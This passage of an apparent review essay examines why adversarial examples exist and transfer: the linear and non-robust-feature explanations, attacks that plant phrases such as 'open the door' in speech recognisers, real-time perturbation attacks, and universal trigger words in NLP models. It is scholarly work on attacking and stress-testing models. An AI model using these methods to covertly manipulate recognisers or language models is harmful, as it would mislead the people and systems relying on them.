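*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. This explanation assumes that a small perturbation stays within a region where the network is linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the paper reports that the straight path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. It concludes that this contradicts the linear explanation.

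The result rules out the strict assumption, but the number of pieces is a poor measure of how much the slope changes from one to the next. A line made of many short segments can still be almost straight. Tiny changes could therefore add up much as Goodfellow and colleagues describe, even if their formula is only approximate. The approximation may be worse for speech, since Carlini and Wagner found that a single step was not enough to make the system transcribe a chosen sentence.

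### Patterns that people do not perceive

The linear explanation describes how small changes can have a large effect, but not why the weights have the values they do. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the weights reflect real patterns in the training data.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

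E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E is the average over the data. The feature is robust if this stays true when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It predicts the right answer in ordinary data, but an attacker can reverse its prediction with a tiny change to the input.

Suppose that in photographs of cats, half of the 10,000 pixels are on average 0.01 brighter and the other half 0.01 darker, and that the reverse is true of dogs. If each pixel also varies at random by about 0.2, nobody could see the pattern. But a network can add the pixels in the first half, subtract those in the second, and divide by 10,000, which reduces the random variation to 0.2/√10,000 = 0.002. The average difference of 0.01 is five times as large, so a network that used this result to tell cats from dogs would be wrong less than once in a million pictures.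 An attacker can reverse the pattern by changing each pixel by 0.02 in the opposite direction.

This example also fits the linear explanation, so the two explanations are compatible. The network adds up tiny differences because they are informative, and the attacker exploits the same sum.

To show that such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels look wrong. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each photograph, they chose a new category, added a slight perturbation that made an ordinary network give that answer, and changed the label to match. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to people. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

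| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| Normal photographs | 95.3% |
| Perturbed, new category chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Perturbed, new category chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The lowest score in the table, 43.7%, is the most striking because it comes from the fixed rule, under which every dog, for instance, might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call normal dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations, and what it learned must also apply to normal photographs. With random categories, the visible shapes don't help, although Ilyas and colleagues mention that a small part of the accuracy in that case can come from robust features that the perturbations changed slightly.

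They also did the reverse. For each photograph, they took an unrelated one and altered it until it produced nearly the same final-stage activity in a network with adversarial training, much as Feather and colleagues later made metamers. An ordinary network trained on the altered images became fairly resistant to perturbations. The training method had not changed, so the resistance must have come from the images.

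Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example has this cause. They cite Nakkiran, who made perturbations that don't rely on useful patterns. A network can't learn to classify normal images from these perturbations, and they don't fool other networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) re-examines the theory across several ways of training networks, including learning without labels, and disputes its conclusion.

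The theory is not specific to images, but it depends on which changes count as small. Ilyas and colleagues point out that people choose that standard, and a network's classifications need not follow it. A pattern in speech is non-robust if an attacker can make it indicate the wrong answer without changing what people hear.

### Why errors should pass between networks

If non-robust features belong to the data, separate networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses such a feature should then mislead all of them. Two linear models show how little they need to have in common. An attacker designs a perturbation for model A by following the signs of its weights. If model B has weights of the same size, and a share a of them have the same signs as in A, B's output shifts by

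εmn(2a − 1)

When the signs agree only by chance, a is 0.5 and the shift is zero. When 60% agree, B's output shifts by a fifth as much as A's. In the image example, that shift is about 2.1, compared with 0.03 for random noise.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this prediction by training five types of network on mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the types that had learned the most from those images. Five types is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if learning from the images and being fooled by the perturbations both depend on shared features.

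Goodfellow and colleagues had already predicted transfer from their own explanation, arguing that networks trained on the same data all come to resemble the same linear classifier. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Transfer between image networks therefore supports both explanations but doesn't show which is better.

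The metamers of most networks were much more specific to one network. This is compatible with the previous point, because metamers show what a network ignores, and training data do little to make two networks ignore the same things. Perturbations exploit the patterns a network uses, and networks are more likely to share these because training favours patterns that work.

### Planted sentences on other recognisers

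In their survey of attacks on voice software, Abdullah and colleagues tested the prediction for speech under conditions that should have favoured it. They trained several copies of DeepSpeech on the same recordings with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the other random choices in training. They then used Carlini and Wagner's method to plant phrases such as "open the door" in 98 recordings that every copy had transcribed correctly.

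None of the 17,243 altered recordings made another copy write the planted phrase, and the phrase did not appear among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts. Another 239,968 altered recordings, produced by a search method chosen because it makes the first model more confident, also failed. The attacks failed even on copies that had the same seed. Abdullah and colleagues explain that graphics cards do not always carry out calculations in the same order, so these copies still ended up slightly different.

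But transfer depended on the planted phrase. When the researchers instead planted the first copy's second most likely transcript, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb", between 6.5% and 40% of the recordings transferred, depending on how loud the perturbation was. With the third most likely transcript, between 3% and 31% did. So the copies shared some weaknesses, but not enough for an attacker to plant an unrelated phrase.

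In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for the causes of this limited transfer. They built a tiny recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine, trained five copies and changed one part of the design at a time. They could not use DeepSpeech, because transfer stayed at zero whatever they changed.

| Recogniser | Planted word or words transferred |
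|---|---|
| Original design | 42% |
| Images of digits as input instead of sound | 19% |
| Learned layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| No recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits in each recording | 4% |

A recurrent layer passes information from each slice of sound to the next. The original design outputs a string of letters, as DeepSpeech does, so one wrong letter can spoil the planted word. The version that assigns one label to each clip works like an image classifier, and planted words almost always transferred between its copies.

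The result for images is misleading by itself because the researchers joined the rows of each picture into one long list and processed it as if it were sound, which separates vertically adjacent pixels. When they trained ordinary image networks on digits, the perturbations transferred every time. The way a speech recogniser works, rather than anything about sound, therefore seems to block transfer.

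Simple multiplication can explain most of the drop for four digits. If each digit transfers 42% of the time, independently of the others, all four do so

0.42⁴ ≈ 0.03

or 3% of the time, close to the 4% in the table. With 30 possible words, each transfers 19% of the time, and a five-word phrase would succeed about once in 4,000 attempts. A recogniser that knows hundreds of thousands of words should do so far less often still. The complete failures with DeepSpeech are therefore compatible with a fair amount of overlap between the copies.

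But no single part of the design explains why the attacks fail to transfer. When Abdullah and colleagues trained full-size recognisers without a recurrent layer, the planted phrases still didn't transfer, even though removing this layer had more than doubled transfer in the small recogniser. They expected real recognisers to remain safe from this kind of attack, because a useful recogniser needs long transcripts and a large vocabulary.

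### Recognisers that learn from unlabelled speech

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) soon contradicted that expectation in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, planting sentences that transferred between large recognisers. Their attack worked on models that first learn from recordings without transcripts. In this stage, called self-supervised pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden parts of each recording from the rest. It then learns to transcribe from a smaller set of transcribed recordings.

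Olivier and colleagues took 85 recordings of people reading aloud and searched for perturbations that worked on two such models at once, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. They used a third model to choose which version to keep, and switched off random parts of the models during the search so that the perturbations could not depend on the details of one network. The perturbations were 30 dB quieter than the speech, with about 3% of its amplitude. They then tested the files on twelve other recognisers.

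| Recognisers | Planted words written | Error rate against the real words |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same kind of recordings | 50% to 81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on other or additional recordings | 20% and 22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

The middle column is one minus the word error rate, measured against the planted sentence, so 81% does not mean the recogniser transcribed 81% of the sentences perfectly. The last column is capped at 100%.

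The last column is at least as relevant to the two explanations as the planted words, which have received most of the attention. The four recognisers without this pretraining hardly ever wrote what the attacker wanted, but they got most of the real words wrong. Three of them had error rates of about 3% on normal recordings, and the fourth had a rate of 21.7%. Random noise at this level is very unlikely to have had such an effect. In a 2026 experiment on Wav2Vec2, white noise ten times as powerful, relative to the speech, changed the error rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. So the perturbations must have affected something that these recognisers shared with the models used to make the perturbations.

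To test whether pretraining was responsible, Olivier and colleagues compared versions of Wav2Vec2 with and without it. Perturbations made on fully trained versions with pretraining got at least 25% of the planted characters into the transcripts of every other pretrained version, but only 7% to 11% into those of versions trained from scratch. The versions trained from scratch were also less accurate, so the researchers added pretrained versions that had learned to transcribe from only one or ten hours of speech. Their accuracy was similar or worse, but perturbations from the stronger models still transferred to them. Perturbations made on these weaker versions transferred poorly, however, so pretraining seems to be necessary but not sufficient for this kind of transfer.

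### A sentence as a narrow target

Olivier and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the number of possible outputs. An attack on CIFAR-10 has to produce one specific label out of ten. An attack on speech recognition that targets a five-word sequence has to produce one out of about 10²⁶, given an English vocabulary of 170,000 words. They tested this explanation by making an image attack more specific and a speech attack less specific.

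The image test required perturbations that made a network rank several labels in a chosen order. For a picture of an aeroplane, the network might have to give "car" as the most likely label, "bird" as the second and "frog" as the third. When only the top label mattered, the perturbation transferred to another network more than 30% of the time. With more ranks, the rate dropped to nearly 10%, the reported rate for a random model. The perturbations still worked more than 95% of the time on the network they were made for. An image attack can therefore stop transferring simply because the attacker specifies more of the ranking.

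For the speech test, they trained five small recognisers and tried only to add the word "But" to the start of the transcript. They made 100 altered recordings on each recogniser and tested them on the other four. On average, 18% transferred, compared with none of the whole phrases that Abdullah and colleagues had planted in DeepSpeech. "But" is short and often starts a sentence, so a small change to the recording may be enough to add it. The rate might be lower for a less likely word. Still, the result agrees with the successes on a different recogniser for transcripts that were already likely.

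Olivier and colleagues connect this with the features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. A more specific target requires the attacker to reverse more features, and the attack works on the second recogniser only if that recogniser uses all of them in a similar way. Recognisers can differ because speech is redundant. People can understand speech with most of its frequencies removed, so one recogniser might rely on low frequencies and another on high ones, with equally good results. A model that has to predict the hidden parts of a recording must learn much more about the sound, so two such models should differ less.

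This would explain the results well, but Olivier and colleagues did not measure the overlap, which they say would be difficult. Their six best results also came from models trained on the same kind of recordings. The drop to about 20% with other recordings suggests that similar training data matter as well as the training method. The theory of non-robust features would predict this, since the features come from the data.

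The transfer experiments can't show that the shared features are useful, which is the theory's central claim, because two recognisers could share a weakness that never helps them transcribe normal speech. Ilyas and colleagues tested this claim for images with their experiment on mislabelled images, and the same method could work with short spoken words. Researchers could perturb recordings of "yes" until a recogniser transcribes them as "no", label them "no", do the same for other words, and train a new recogniser on these recordings alone. If the new recogniser then handled normal speech well, the perturbations would have to contain patterns that also hold in normal speech.

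### What a decoder adds

Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT normally use CTC rather than a decoder like Whisper's. The word patterns a decoder has learned may have led Whisper to write "take" for "pick", but they could also make attacks harder by helping the recogniser correct a misleading sound from context.

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this, although the language model in its experiment is part of the attack rather than the recogniser. The attack is designed to disrupt the transcription of live speech, where an attacker can't know what the speaker will say next. The system first transcribes one to four seconds of speech. A language model, Llama 3 8B, then predicts how the sentence will continue, and a second network uses the sound and the text to produce a perturbation for the next three seconds. The perturbation has a tenth of the amplitude of the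 speech and only has to make the transcript wrong.

The attack raised Wav2Vec2's word error rate from about 2% to as much as 35.6%. A version of the attack that used no text raised it to 15.2% under the same conditions. Xie and colleagues conclude that predicting the speaker's words helps the attacker a great deal.

Xie and colleagues' own results make it doubtful that the attack works by anticipating the speaker's words. When they replaced the predicted words with a transcript of what the speaker went on to say, the error rate was only 23.5%, though the real words should have worked at least as well as the predicted ones. They accept that the prediction does not have to be right, and attribute the effect to the presence of text itself. It would be useful to know whether unrelated text works too.

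Their best figures also depend on the perturbation being ready instantly, but the system needs about 0.6 seconds to make one. Averaged over the four listening times, the error rate with no delay was 27.9% with text and 15.6% without it. The averages were 19.2% and 17.1% with a half-second delay, and 17.0% and 14.2% with a full second, so most of the advantage of using text disappears under realistic conditions.

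The transfer results are more direct evidence about the decoder. Perturbations made for Wav2Vec2 raised HuBERT's error rate from about 2% to as much as 19%, and those made for HuBERT raised Wav2Vec2's to as much as 12%. Four versions of the attack had almost no effect on the small version of Whisper, which has a decoder. Its error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%.

Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder may use the surrounding words to override a damaged stretch of sound. But they also point out that Whisper was trained on far more transcribed speech than the other two models, and that it starts from a spectrogram while those models start from the waveform. Any of these differences could have stopped the attack, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

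There is also some evidence against the decoder being the main source of protection. Speech2Text, one of the recognisers Olivier and colleagues tested, also has a decoder, yet it got 63% of the real words wrong, even though the perturbations were quieter than those of Xie and colleagues. The comparison is uneven, because Olivier and colleagues searched for a separate perturbation for each complete recording and did not have to work in real time. Still, the result shows that a decoder alone is not enough to protect a recogniser from a perturbation made on other models.

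A decoder offers even less protection from an attacker who knows its parameters, since both Lingvo and Whisper have transcribed planted sentences. It can also help the attacker, because the first planted words make the rest of the sentence more likely. Neither explanation for image errors covers this effect, since both concern a perturbation that changes a single answer, with no earlier output to add to the effect.

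### Added words instead of faint noise

Typed text doesn't allow arbitrarily small changes, whereas an attacker can raise a pixel's value by 0.4% of its range. The embeddings of a short sentence may contain tens of thousands of numbers, but the attacker can't adjust them separately, because changing a token replaces its whole embedding.

The sum of many tiny changes, εmn, therefore has no direct equivalent in text. Linear behaviour can still help an attacker choose which word to use. If e is the embedding of the present token, e′ that of a possible replacement and L the loss that the attacker wants to reduce, the estimated change is

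(e′ − e) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the embedding. This treats the model as linear all the way from one token to the other. Since the two may be far apart, the estimate is often poor, which is why the search for evil twins also had to try out the most promising replacements.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used such a search to find trigger phrases, which cause the same error when added to many different inputs. In one task, a program judged whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. When the first sentence did imply the second, adding a single word such as "nobody" to the start of the second reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. They also added a longer phrase to paragraphs in which another program looked for answers to questions. That program then answered 72% of "why" questions with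 "to kill american people", which was part of the added phrase.

The triggers also worked on models that the search had not used. Wallace and colleagues traced this partly to the training data, by measuring how strongly each word was associated with each label:

log [P(label | word) / P(label)]

The value is zero if the word is unrelated to the label. Suppose that a third of all pairs are contradictions, but that 95% of those with "nobody" in the second sentence are. The value is then ln(0.95/0.333), or about 1.05. Many triggers were among the words most strongly associated with a label. The people who wrote contradictions for the training data had often used words such as "nobody", so a model could do well by relying on them.

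In one respect, the word "nobody" is a good example of a non-robust feature. It helps a model predict the right label in the training data, but an attacker can reverse the prediction by adding it to the input. The pattern comes from the data, so it is unsurprising that several models learned it. The theory may be easier to check in text than in images, because researchers can count how often a word occurs with each label.

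But the resemblance is incomplete, because people can read the added word. They can probably guess why a model would take "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, so the error is only partly alien. The phrase about killing Americans is stranger, since a reader would see at once that it doesn't belong in the paragraph.

This visibility also makes it hard to repeat Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with text. Researchers could add "nobody" to many sentence pairs, label them all as contradictions and train a new model on them. If that model then recognised some contradictions in normal text, it would have learned from a word that everyone can see. Hidden characters would avoid this problem, but ordinary sentences rarely contain them, so a model that had learned to rely on them would have nothing to use in normal text.
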